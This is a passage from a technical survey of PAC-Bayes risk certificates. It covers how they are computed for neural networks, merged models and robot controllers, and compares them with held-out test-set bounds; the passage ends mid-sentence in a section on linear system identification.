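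*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) gives a full recipe. The prior is a Gaussian for each weight, with its mean μ₀ at the random value from which training starts and the same standard deviation σ₀ throughout. The posterior is also a Gaussian for each weight, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, so training has to find twice as many numbers as usual. The KL divergence is a sum over the weights, to which each weight contributes

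½ [ ln(σ₀²/σ²) + (μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1 ].

When σ = σ₀, the KL divergence depends only on the distance moved, as in the controller example earlier. Making σ smaller than σ₀ increases the divergence. Halving it adds about 0.32 per weight, or about 318,000 for a million weights. With 60,000 data points, the Seeger–Maurer bound would then exceed 0.99 even if the training error were zero. To keep the bound useful, the posterior can therefore be precise only about the weights that need it, and the network has to work with some noise in the others.

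Gradient descent can't minimize the error rate directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predicted labels, so the gradient is zero. The recipe instead uses the log-loss, which machine-learning papers call cross-entropy. To keep the loss between 0 and 1, it raises any probability below 0.00001 to that value and divides the log-loss by ln(100,000), about 11.5.

This *surrogate loss* is suitable for training but hard to interpret. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.49, it makes an error, yet the scaled loss is only 0.06. A bound on the surrogate risk therefore does not bound the error rate, and the final certificate has to use the actual errors.

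The training objective is an explicit bound that gradient descent can minimise. One choice is the bound by Thiemann and colleagues with its tunable λ. Another, which gave the best certificates in the paper's experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, is

( √(r(Q) + B/2) + √(B/2) )²,

where B is the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer bound and r(Q) is the average surrogate loss. With a loss of 0.05 and the B of the running case in the previous section, it gives 0.081, the same as the bound by Thiemann and colleagues at its best λ.

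Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number V for every weight from a standard Gaussian, and set the weight to W = μ + σV. If μ is 0.30, σ is 0.05 and V is −1.2, the network runs with a weight of 0.24.
2. Compute the objective on a small batch of training data, using the weights W.
3. Use backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, to find how the objective changes with W. This derivative applies directly to μ, and multiplying it by V gives the derivative for σ.
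4. Add the derivatives of the KL term, and move μ and σ a small step downhill.

If we write W as μ + σV, all the randomness is in V, whose distribution never changes, so for each draw of V the loss is an ordinary function of μ and σ. Calculating the gradient takes at most about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. Because each step uses fresh noise, training favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change a little.

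### Computing the certificate

After training, we need r(Q) for the actual error rate, and this is an average over infinitely many networks. The recipe draws m networks from Q, measures their average training error and adds a margin for the sampling. If r̂ is the average over the m networks, then with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

kl(r̂||r(Q)) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/m.

Solving this for r(Q) gives an upper limit, which replaces the unknown value in the Seeger–Maurer bound. The certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ over both the data and the sampled networks. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) restates this guarantee for any loss with known lower and upper limits.

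*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* uses δ′ = 0.01 and 150,000 sampled networks. In the running case, with 10,000 data points, a KL divergence of 50 and a sampled training error of 0.05, allowing for error in sampling the networks raises the certificate from 0.077 to 0.079. With only 1,000 sampled networks, it would rise to 0.108. δ′ covers bad luck in sampling networks, and δ covers bad luck in collecting the data. More computing time can reduce only the bad luck in sampling networks.

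Engineers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the prior's width σ₀. Trying several learning rates for the posterior doesn't loosen the certificate, but each value tried for the prior's width needs its own share of δ, which loosens it slightly. According to the paper, even 42 million combinations of settings would add only about 0.0006 to the limit on the kl when the certificate is computed on 30,000 data points. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, runs with lower certificates also tended to have lower test errors, so the certificate was a reasonable guide for choosing the settings.

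### The objective and the certificate can differ

The paper reports that the KL term tends to dominate training, so the posterior often stays close to the prior. Some researchers multiply the KL term by a small number during training, which lets the weights move further from the prior. The certificate remains valid as long as it includes the full KL term. For one MNIST network with a random prior, this change cut the randomised predictor's test error from 5.1% to 3.1% but raised the certificate from 0.217 to 0.282, so an engineer who compared only certificates would have chosen the less accurate network.

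*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) weighs the two terms of the objective by computing the gradient of the Seeger–Maurer limit itself, without explicit approximations. The limit has no explicit formula, but the equation that defines it shows how it changes with the training error and B. In the running case, the limit rises by 1.21 times any small increase in training error and by 2.63 times any small increase in B. With 10,000 data points, this gives the two terms the same relative weight as a Gibbs posterior with λ of about 4,600. Unlike a fixed λ, the relative weight adjusts as training proceeds.

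The exact gradient is exact only for the loss in the objective. When García-Pérez and colleagues trained on the surrogate loss, the exact gradient gave a bound of 0.356 on the error rate, while one of their approximate formulas gave 0.335. The approximation gave the KL term less weight, which happened to suit the error rate better. They then found that the error rate was roughly proportional to the surrogate loss during training, so they estimated the ratio as they trained and scaled the gradient by it. This lowered the exact method's bound on the error rate to 0.325 but raised its bound on the surrogate risk from 0.165 to 0.205. A designer therefore has to decide before training which loss matters, since improving the bound on one can worsen the bound on the other.

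### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior centred on random weights is a poor starting point, because a useful network is usually far away from it. A data-dependent prior reduces the distance. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, the procedure is to

- set aside half of the training data and train an ordinary network on it,
- centre the prior on that network's weights, with a fixed width σ₀,
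- start the posterior at the prior and train it on all the data, and
- compute the certificate on the half that did not influence the prior.

The first half of the data fixes the prior. The second half is still an i.i.d. sample that played no part in choosing the prior, so the bound stays valid even though the posterior depends on both halves. For a fully connected MNIST network, KL/n fell from 0.138 to 0.001 despite the smaller n, but a divergence that small may mean the posterior learns little beyond the prior.

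The correction for trying several priors also applies here if the engineer tries different ways of splitting the data, or chooses a training time or width by checking the prior's error on the certificate data. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid data-dependent priors because, they argue, the method becomes a more complicated train–test split on harder tasks.

In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) use the same construction to pursue *self-certified learning*, which they define as using all the available data to learn a predictor and, at the same time, certify it with a tight bound. They count a bound as tight if it has the same order of magnitude as the best test errors reported for the dataset, a much stronger requirement than being non-vacuous. Every data point helps to train the posterior, whereas traditional practice holds some data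 out of training for choosing settings and for the final test. This difference should matter most when data are scarce.

But no data remain for an independent test, so the user must rely on the bound and its assumptions. The method also needs more computation than ordinary training, because it has twice as many parameters and computing the certificate requires sampling many networks. The certificate describes the average over those networks, and in the experiments the randomised predictor draws new weights for every input.

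### Learning an optimisation algorithm

PAC-Bayes theory also covers hypotheses that aren't classifiers. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) applies it to algorithms that solve optimisation problems, such as reconstructing an image from noisy measurements. Here a hypothesis is one choice of values for the algorithm's adjustable parameters, and a data point is an entire optimisation problem. The loss measures how good the algorithm's output is after a fixed number of steps.

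The problem is drawn at random from some application, and the parameters from Q. Training optimises Q by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound on example problems. The bound then certifies the average loss of the output on new problems from the same application, with the parameters drawn from Q.

Guarantees for optimisation algorithms usually come from worst-case analysis, which covers every problem in a mathematical class, including pathological ones that never occur in practice. It also restricts the designer to algorithms simple enough to analyse by hand. Sucker and colleagues give up the guarantee for every problem to gain speed on typical ones. In four experiments, on problems ranging from well-behaved to irregular, their learned algorithms reached lower losses than standard methods in the same number of steps. Their guarantee would not carry over to an application with a different mix of problems,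 and even in the right application an individual run can do badly.

A fast algorithm would be of little use if it sometimes failed to converge, so Sucker and colleagues learn the prior from separate example problems and restrict it to parameters for which the algorithm converges often enough. The posterior cannot give weight to parameters that the prior excludes, so a stricter constraint protects convergence but leaves less room for speed. To handle losses that have no fixed upper limit, they assume limits on how badly the algorithm can behave.

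### Producing a predictor from a dataset

Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*, move most of the learning to an earlier stage. They train a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that takes a small dataset for a new task and directly outputs the weights of another network, which is the predictor for that task. They train it on many earlier tasks, optimising it so that its predictors do well on further data from each task.

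The hypernetwork compresses the dataset into a short description, then turns the description into a predictor's weights. The certificate depends on the complexity of the description, not on the number of weights. In the PAC-Bayes version, the description is a short list of numbers, with a prior fixed in advance and a posterior that depends on the new dataset. The description is drawn at random from the posterior, and the bound certifies the average risk of the resulting predictors on the new task.

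Another version uses a deterministic predictor. The hypernetwork selects a few data points, possibly with a short discrete message, and builds the predictor from those alone. The certificate, called a *sample-compression* bound, uses the errors on the remaining points and a penalty for the number of selections the hypernetwork could have made. Suppose it selects 5 points out of 1,000, and the resulting classifier makes no errors on the other 995. There are about 8 × 10^12 ways to select five points. If all are equally likely in advance and δ = 0.05, the bound limits that single classifier's error rate to 0.032.

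Leblanc and colleagues also combine the two, using a few selected points and a message of continuous numbers. The bound then averages over the message, and a disintegrated version covers a single message drawn at random.

In all these versions, the user computes the certificate from the new task's data after fixing the hypernetwork. If the new task is unlike the earlier ones, the predictor will probably be poor and its certificate high, but the bound remains valid. The new task's data must still be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them, because n counts only the data points in that task, however many earlier tasks were used to train the hypernetwork.

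## How tight are the bounds for neural networks, and do they beat a held-out test?

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used PAC-Bayes theory to give the first non-vacuous error bounds for neural networks with many more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with millions of weights on tens of thousands of digits from a two-class version of MNIST. Their PAC-Bayes bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, depending on the network, while bounds from held-out data were around 3%.

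These certificates were loose, but older theory gave no usable limit at all. Bounds based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is, become vacuous on MNIST once a network's first layer has 72 units. Dziugaite and Roy found that bounds based on the size of the weights were vacuous too. They suspected that training ends in regions where many nearby weight settings work almost as well, so they started from an ordinary trained network and ran gradient descent on a PAC-Bayes bound to find a broad Gaussian posterior around the trained weights.

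### Image classifiers up to 2022

Later work covered all ten digits and harder images. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compared their certificates with those of Zhou and colleagues (2018) and those from the method of *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*. The training sets have 60,000 images for MNIST, 50,000 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and about 1.3 million for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

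| Method | Prior | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | fixed without data | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| *Tighter risk certificates* | fixed without data | 21.7% | 90.0% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | fixed without data | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| *Tighter risk certificates* | learned from part of the data | 1.5% | 16.7% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | learned from part of the data | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |

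Random guessing has an error rate of 90% on the first two datasets and 99.9% on ImageNet. The 21.7% certificate on MNIST is about four times the network's test error of 5.1%. With a learned prior, the gap is far smaller. Test error is 1.0% for the network with the 1.5% certificate and 14.9% for the CIFAR-10 network with the 16.7% certificate.

Lotfi and colleagues lowered the bounds for fixed priors by compressing the network. They trained it in a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, rounded the result to a few learned values, and encoded it in as few bits as they could. Their prior roughly halves a network's probability for each extra bit in its description, so a network of l bits has a KL divergence of about l × ln 2. Their MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, which gives a divergence of about 2,100, or 0.035 per training image. The network behind the 46% certificate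 took 6.23 kilobytes, and at that size the Seeger–Maurer limit would be about 44% even with no training errors.

Pre-training also tightens the bound, because describing the change to an already useful network takes fewer bits. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, the error bound on CIFAR-10 dropped from 58.2% to 35.1%.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Another way to keep the divergence small is to learn only a few numbers. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (Kim, Gouk and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to model merging, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one network. Only the averaging coefficients depend on the new task. There may be one coefficient or seven, however large the networks are. The prior and posterior are Gaussians over those coefficients.

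The experiments used 100 labelled examples per task. The image experiments merged versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision model with about 88 million parameters, and the text experiments merged versions of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion. The image results below are for seven coefficients trained with the bound as the objective.

| Task | Model | Test error | Certified error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
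| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CLIP | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CLIP | 34.0% | 54.1% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | CLIP | 34.1% | 61.3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | CLIP | 64.5% | 77.6% |
| Adjective order (Hyperbaton) | Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 35.7% |
| Sports understanding | Mistral-7B | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Following directions (Navigate) | Mistral-7B | 49.2% | 58.4% |

These numbers are remarkable for 100 examples, though few engineers would accept a device based on them. The method also quickly stops working as the number of coefficients grows. With a separate coefficient for each layer, 196 in total, ordinary training gave a vacuous certificate on every image task. On EuroSAT, the published figures imply a KL divergence of around 850, which is far too large for 100 data points. Merging can also fail to learn the task. On 10 of the 27 language tasks that Kim and colleagues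 tried with Mistral-7B, the certificate for the merged model was vacuous.

For some tasks, testing the original model gives a tighter error bound than merging does. The original Mistral-7B made 21 errors on the 100 Hyperbaton examples. Because those examples had no part in choosing the model, a test-set bound applies directly and limits its error to about 29% at 95% confidence. The merged model's certificate is 35.7%. Merging helped much more on tasks where the original model failed almost completely. On a causal judgement task, the original got 92 of the 100 examples wrong, and the merged model has a certificate of 65.5%.

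*Bound to Disagree* bounds a network's error without changing the network. It bounds the error of a simpler *surrogate* model, then measures how often the two models give different labels. The network's error rate can't exceed the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The paper applies this method to a small convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.5%, and a larger one on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.8%. The resulting bounds hold with 99% confidence.

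| How the surrogate gets its certificate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Sample compression | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compressed description of the weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The lowest figures in both columns come from a surrogate with an ordinary test-set bound. The PAC-Bayes surrogates' own bounds were good, at 2.3% and 14.0%, but their KL divergences were below 5, so almost all their learning happened in the prior. Using a surrogate makes sense when inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. The experiments measured disagreement on roughly 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images. If an engineer had labels for those images, testing the target directly would give bounds of about 0.7% and 6.6%.

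The same paper certifies two language models fine-tuned on product reviews, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a certificate of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but its certificate was 0.152, close to the 0.18 at which a certificate is vacuous.

Researchers have also derived bounds for language model training. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2024 method that restricts the weights to a finite set gave non-vacuous bounds for models of around 100 million parameters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that later versions give such bounds for models with billions of parameters. These bounds limit the average loss in predicting text. Deriving them takes extra steps because that loss has no upper limit and neighbouring words are not independent.

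### The same data used as a test set

An obvious alternative to a learned prior is to stop training after the first part of the data and test the resulting network on the second part. That network would have been the centre of the prior.

Lotfi and colleagues found that when their method was free to move away from a learned prior, it hardly moved. The KL divergence fell almost to zero, and the certificate became a variant of Hoeffding's bound on validation data. Applying Hoeffding's bound directly to the prior network gave bounds at least as tight as earlier published certificates that used learned priors.

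*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* compares 14 published certificates with a held-out test, all at 96.5% confidence. The table below shows nine of them. The last column gives the number of data points available for the certificate or the test. The percentage after each CIFAR-10 entry is the share of the data used to train the prior.

| Dataset and network | PAC-Bayes | Test-set bound | Test error | Points |
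| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bioresponse | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% | 1,500 |
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% | 1,840 |
| Mammography | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 4,473 |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% | 18,124 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 30,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.2% | 30,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 30,000 |
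| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% | 18,000 |

The test-set bound is lower in every case but Electricity (13 of 14), by 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points. The comparison is reconstructed from published error rates, so small differences mean little. But it uses the Chernoff form of the test-set bound, and the exact binomial form would be slightly lower. The test-set bound also applies to one fixed network and takes almost no computation.

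For the fully connected MNIST network, the PAC-Bayes bound is looser than the test-set bound. The KL divergence is only 0.001 per certificate point, but together with the ln(2√n/δ) term it raises the bound from 2.2% to 2.8%. To match the test-set bound at that divergence, the posterior's average error on the certificate data would have to be about 1.5%, a quarter below the measured test error, and training on the second half of MNIST doesn't improve the network that much.

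### When avoiding a held-out set pays

Data are hardest to spare for a test set when they are scarce, but that is also when the fixed terms in a PAC-Bayes bound loosen it most. If an engineer checks one fixed classifier on 30 points and finds one error, the exact binomial bound limits its risk to 14.9% at 95% confidence, and the Chernoff form limits it to 17.7%. The Seeger–Maurer bound gives 25.1%, even though the classifier learned nothing from these points and the KL divergence is zero.

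Foong and colleagues tested whether a better-designed PAC-Bayes bound could overcome this handicap. They generated simple classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs and 30 to 60 data points, and optimised the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound together for tightness on such tasks. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound but still looser than the binomial one. Foong and colleagues also proved that no comparison function in the generic PAC-Bayes template recovers the binomial bound when Q = P, so closing the gap would take a different kind of proof.

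Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Foong and colleagues on real data. They randomly deleted up to 98% of the points in four datasets, which left 92 in Spambase and 75 in Bioresponse. On those two, the test-set bounds rose to between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% on Spambase and below 50% on Bioresponse. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree because they used different datasets and training methods.

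The size of the test sets probably matters more. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues held out 10% of the data, which for Spambase is nine points. Even if a classifier gets all nine right, the test-set bound on its error is 31%, so it could not have been tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. They saw similar results when they held out 20%, but even a perfect score on those 18 points gives a bound of 17%. If they had held out half, four errors on 46 points would have given a bound of about 20%, close to the PAC-Bayes figure. Nobody who wanted a tight bound would choose a nine-point test set, so the experiment shows that a small test set gives a loose bound, but not that PAC-Bayes gives a tighter bound than the best split.

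A rough calculation suggests when avoiding the test set does pay. Take 100 examples and 95% confidence. An engineer who trains on 50, tests on the other 50 and finds 12 errors can certify 36%. There are two ways to match that with the Seeger–Maurer bound, assuming a KL divergence of 1 in both:

- With a learned prior and 50 certificate points, the posterior's average error on those points must be 13% or less.
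- With a prior fixed in advance and all 100 points in the certificate, an average error of 19% is enough.

The first requires the second half of the data to cut the error almost in half. The second is more plausible, but only a model with very few adjustable numbers will have a divergence near 1 from a prior chosen without using the data. Merging meets this condition, and a controller with a handful of gains might too. Kim and colleagues report that in their merging experiments even learned priors usually gave better certificates than a half-and-half split. By the calculation above, this can happen only if the last examples improve the model a great deal or training on half the data goes badly wrong.

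For a large network with thousands of labelled examples to spare, the held-out test is tighter, cheaper and easier to check.

### What the prior has to know already

A certificate can be valid without explaining why a network generalises. The clearest example is a test-set bound, which is valid however the network was made and contains no information about training. An engineer deciding whether to release a classifier may need only a valid certificate. But researchers have presented PAC-Bayes bounds as an explanation of why large networks generalise, and *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* disputes this.

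The argument rests on the paper's theorem that, for most bounds, the best certificate depends only on how the prior distributes weight over training errors. Suppose a posterior favours one of two predictors that have the same training error and the same prior weight. Giving them equal posterior weight leaves the average training error unchanged and lowers the KL divergence. The best posterior therefore treats predictors with equal training error alike, and we need only a histogram of training errors under the prior to compute its bound. Bounds that use the variance of the loss are an exception.

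The histogram has one dimension, however many weights the network has. The paper offers this as a partial explanation for the old puzzle of why the KL divergence often doesn't grow with network size. A larger network with a learned prior starts with lower errors, so the posterior needs to move less from the prior.

A second theorem shows that moving prior weight towards lower training errors can only improve the best certificate. Any target certificate therefore requires some minimum prior weight on good predictors. For Catoni's linear bound with 60,000 points and a target of 1.5%, the prior must, according to the paper, put at least 5 × 10^−11 of its weight on predictors with training errors below 1%.

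An uninformed prior falls far short of this requirement. If it assigned labels to the MNIST images at random, the chance of an error rate below 1.65% would be less than 10^−50,000. The paper also describes a much better-informed hypothetical prior, which already sorts the images into 20 pure clusters and assigns each cluster a digit at random. The probability that all 20 digits are correct is 10^−20, which is still too low.

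The 10^−11 threshold for the prior weight depends heavily on the choice of bound, as the paper acknowledges. With the 20-cluster prior, the KL divergence is only 46. Catoni's linear form then gives about 2.0%, which misses the target, but the Seeger–Maurer bound gives 0.09%, which is well below it. For a posterior with no training errors, the Seeger–Maurer bound can certify 1.5% with a prior weight as small as 10^−390, so 10^−11 is not a general requirement. The argument still holds, because a prior that labels every image at random misses even the 10^−390 threshold by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude.

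The theorem limits what a certificate can explain about generalisation. Suppose a method certifies an error of at most 12% on real labels and 100% on shuffled ones. Then, even before the data were used, the prior must have given more weight to networks that fit the real labels than to networks that fit the shuffled ones. Gaussian priors over the weights of very deep, very wide networks don't do this, because under them the network's output barely depends on its input. A prior built by training on half the data does include good networks, but the certificate doesn't explain why that training produced a network that generalises.

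### The case for simplicity priors

Wilson accepts that everything depends on the prior, and argues that a preference for simple solutions is a suitable one. A designer can state this preference without looking at any dataset. He calls it a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows for higher powers. It matches or beats unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and 15, on simple and complicated data and at every sample size he tried. He thinks large networks behave the same way, in that they can fit random labels but find solutions with short descriptions on structured data.

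The prior gives a hypothesis h a weight of about 2^−K(h), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute K(h), but any compressed file gives an upper limit on it. For a file of C bits and a loss with range Δ, the bound is

R(h) ≤ r(h) + Δ √( [C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)] / 2n ).

An engineer can train a network in any way, compress it, measure the compressed network's training loss, and insert the file size into the bound. For a one-megabyte file, which has 8 million bits, the margin would be almost seven times the range of the loss with 60,000 data points and a tenth of the range with 280 million independent points. Very large training sets can therefore make bounds informative for very large models, if the models compress well.

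The experiments of Lotfi and colleagues support Wilson because their certificates depended on structure in the data even though the priors were fixed. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network, which is built to exploit the layout of an image, had a lower certificate than a fully connected network with the same number of weights. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pixels, and both certificates rose to 100% when they shuffled the labels. They also compared training on small random batches with training on the whole dataset at once, since some researchers credit the randomness of small batches with good generalisation. The MNIST certificates were 11.6% and 11.2%, so the randomness seems to make little difference, at least for these bounds.

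*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* discusses the same experiments and attributes their success to compression. On this reading, the bound only turns the observation that a network compresses well into a limit on its error.

Ebtekar and colleagues raise the deeper objection that simplicity depends on the language we use to describe things. Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, because a designer can always give the favoured hypotheses the shortest codes, so calling a prior simple doesn't justify it. The authors still favour short programs, but relative to the information a learner already has. Their objection is harmless when a bound serves as a certificate, since an unsuitable code only makes the bound loose. But if the bound is meant as an explanation, we still need to know why real data have short descriptions in the codes we happen to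 use.

The simplicity prior accounts for most of the gap between guessing and good performance on MNIST, where the error bound is 11.6%, but very little of it on ImageNet, where the bound is 93.5%. Both bounds apply to the compressed network, which may behave differently from the one an engineer would use. Lotfi and colleagues also found that their bounds favoured networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks tend to generalise better in practice. Wilson argues that large models can also compress to small files, in which case better compression methods should lead the bounds to favour larger networks.

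## What has PAC-Bayes certified in robotics, control and dynamical systems?

Each measurement from a moving machine depends on the ones before it, so the standard bounds do not hold if every measurement counts as a data point. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating a whole run as one data point and collecting many independent runs. Others use a single long recording and add terms to the bound for the dependence between its samples. These terms usually contain properties of the machine that nobody has measured.

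### Environments as data points

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, ask how often a robot that has practised in N environments will succeed in a new one. (A preliminary version appeared in 2018.) "Environment" here covers everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as the obstacles, the wind or the object to grasp. They answer the question by translating it into supervised learning:

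| Supervised learning | Robot control |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis: a classifier | A control policy, which turns sensor readings into commands |
| Data point: a labelled example | An environment |
| Prediction: a label | The path the robot follows in that environment |
| Loss: 1 for a wrong label | A cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision |

The bound requires only that the environments be independent draws from one distribution. The sensor readings within a run can be strongly dependent because each run contributes only one cost. The robot's dynamics can be arbitrarily complicated, provided the user can determine the cost of any policy in each training environment, usually by simulation. For a task such as grasping, where failure does little harm, the user could run the real robot instead and would not need a model of it.

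Majumdar and colleagues also account for random disturbances during a run by treating them as extra parameters that the user draws together with the policy. The disturbances have the same distribution under the prior and the posterior, so they add nothing to the KL divergence. This works only if the user can sample the disturbances and they don't depend on which policy is running.

When there are finitely many policies, the user runs each one in every environment and stores the costs. The average cost of a posterior is then a weighted sum of the stored costs. For a fixed penalty size in McAllester's square-root bound, finding the best weights is a convex problem that standard software solves exactly. Majumdar and colleagues solve it for 100 penalty sizes, keep the best result, and compute the final certificate from the tighter Seeger–Maurer bound. When a policy has continuous parameters,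 they use a Gaussian posterior and gradient descent, much as for neural networks.

### Avoiding obstacles in simulation

In the first test, a simulated ground robot drives at 2.5 metres per second for five seconds through an area containing 20 to 40 cylinders. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 20 rays, and the robot steers by a weighted sum of the inverse distances. The 50 candidate policies differ in two numbers that determine the weights. The prior over these policies is uniform, a collision counts as a loss of 1, and the certificates hold with 99% confidence. Majumdar and colleagues then estimated the actual collision rate from 100,000 new environments.

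| Training environments | Certified collision rate | Estimated collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The extra environments barely improve the robot's driving, but they tighten the certificate. With only 100 environments, the fixed term ln(2√n/δ) is 7.6, so the certificate could not fall below 7.3%, even for policies that never crashed in training.

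A second version uses a policy with ten adjustable weights and a Gaussian posterior. With 100 environments, its certified collision rate is higher than the first version's, at 22.4%, but its estimated collision rate is lower, at 7.5%. Some of the image classifiers also performed better despite having worse certificates.

The check on new environments also gives a test-set bound, which is much tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 17.8%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a collision rate of 8.7% in 100,000 environments means that the true rate is at most 9.2%, with 99% confidence. Each simulation took about 0.01 seconds, so the check needs roughly 17 minutes of computing. An engineer who can generate as many environments as needed with a program has little reason to use PAC-Bayes for the final certificate. PAC-Bayes makes more sense when environments are hard to obtain, for example when each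 one is a scan of a real building.

### Grasping new objects

In the second task, a simulated robot arm has to lift an object more than 2 centimetres off a table. A data point is an object from ShapeNet, a database of over 50,000 three-dimensional models, and the loss is 1 if the grasp fails. A hypothesis is a setting of the weights in the last three layers of a neural network that takes a depth image and outputs a position and angle for the gripper. The earlier layers come from a network trained on photographs and stay fixed during training. The prior favours grasping near the object's estimated centre of mass.

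Gradient descent again needs a surrogate loss, so Majumdar and colleagues tried 750 grasps on each training object, picked the successful one that tolerated the largest error in angle, and penalised the network for the distance between its grasp and that one.

With 2,000 training objects, the certified failure rate was 29.4%. On 1,000 new objects, the arm failed 18.0% of the time. An ordinary network with the same structure, trained without the KL term, failed about 22% of the time, so the KL term seems to have reduced overfitting here as well as providing a certificate.

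Part of the gap between 29.4% and 18.0% arises because Majumdar and colleagues sampled only 1,000 policies to estimate the posterior's average training cost. At a training failure rate of 18%, the allowance for that sampling is about five percentage points, whereas with 30,000 samples it would be about one. They suggest that more samples would improve the bound. Even then, the test on new objects would probably have given a tighter bound, because 180 failures in 1,000 trials imply a failure rate of at most about 21% at 99% confidence.

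### The drone

The hardware test used a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that takes off vertically and then flies forward on wings. It had to fly between large cylinders at 2 metres per second for five seconds, in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres, and land safely. The candidates were 100 steering policies of the same kind as the ground robot's. Majumdar and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated environments, and the certificate bounds the failure rate at 11.4% with 99% confidence. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights through new obstacle layouts.

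Two failures in 20 flights are consistent with the certificate but are a weak test of it, because they are consistent with any true failure rate from about 2% to 28% (a 90% interval). Showing from flights alone, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 11.4% would have taken 39 flights in a row without a failure.

Strictly speaking, the certificate also applies only to the simulator. Majumdar and colleagues measured how the real drone turns and fitted two constants in a simple model of its motion, with height and pitch held fixed. The drone has no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked it and a computer calculated what a 40-ray sensor would have measured. If the turning model is slightly wrong, the real flights have a different failure rate from the simulated ones, and δ does not cover that difference. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a looser certificate for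 new environments from a somewhat different distribution, but the user must supply a limit on the difference between the distributions.

### Learning a model from one recording

Control engineers often have just one long recording from a single machine, called the *plant*. Fitting a mathematical model to such a recording is called *system identification*. The standard models are *linear time-invariant* (LTI) systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state, the inputs and random noise. In PAC-Bayes terms, a hypothesis is an LTI model that predicts the next output from past measurements, a data point is one time step, and the loss is usually the squared prediction error. Errors at successive time steps are dependent, and the loss has no upper limit.

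Eringis, Leth and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayesian theory for stochastic LTI systems*, gave a PAC-Bayes bound for LTI systems without inputs. They start from the linear form of the bound and keep the exponential moment as a separate term Ψ:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + [ KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ ]/λ.

Hoeffding's lemma cannot limit Ψ here, so Eringis and colleagues assume instead that the output is Gaussian. The N prediction errors of a fixed model then form one Gaussian vector, and its covariance matrix describes all the dependence between them. A change of coordinates turns the vector into independent standard Gaussian numbers. The sum of the squared errors is at least ρ times the sum of the squares of those numbers, where ρ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Statisticians know the distribution of such a sum, and for a single output this gives

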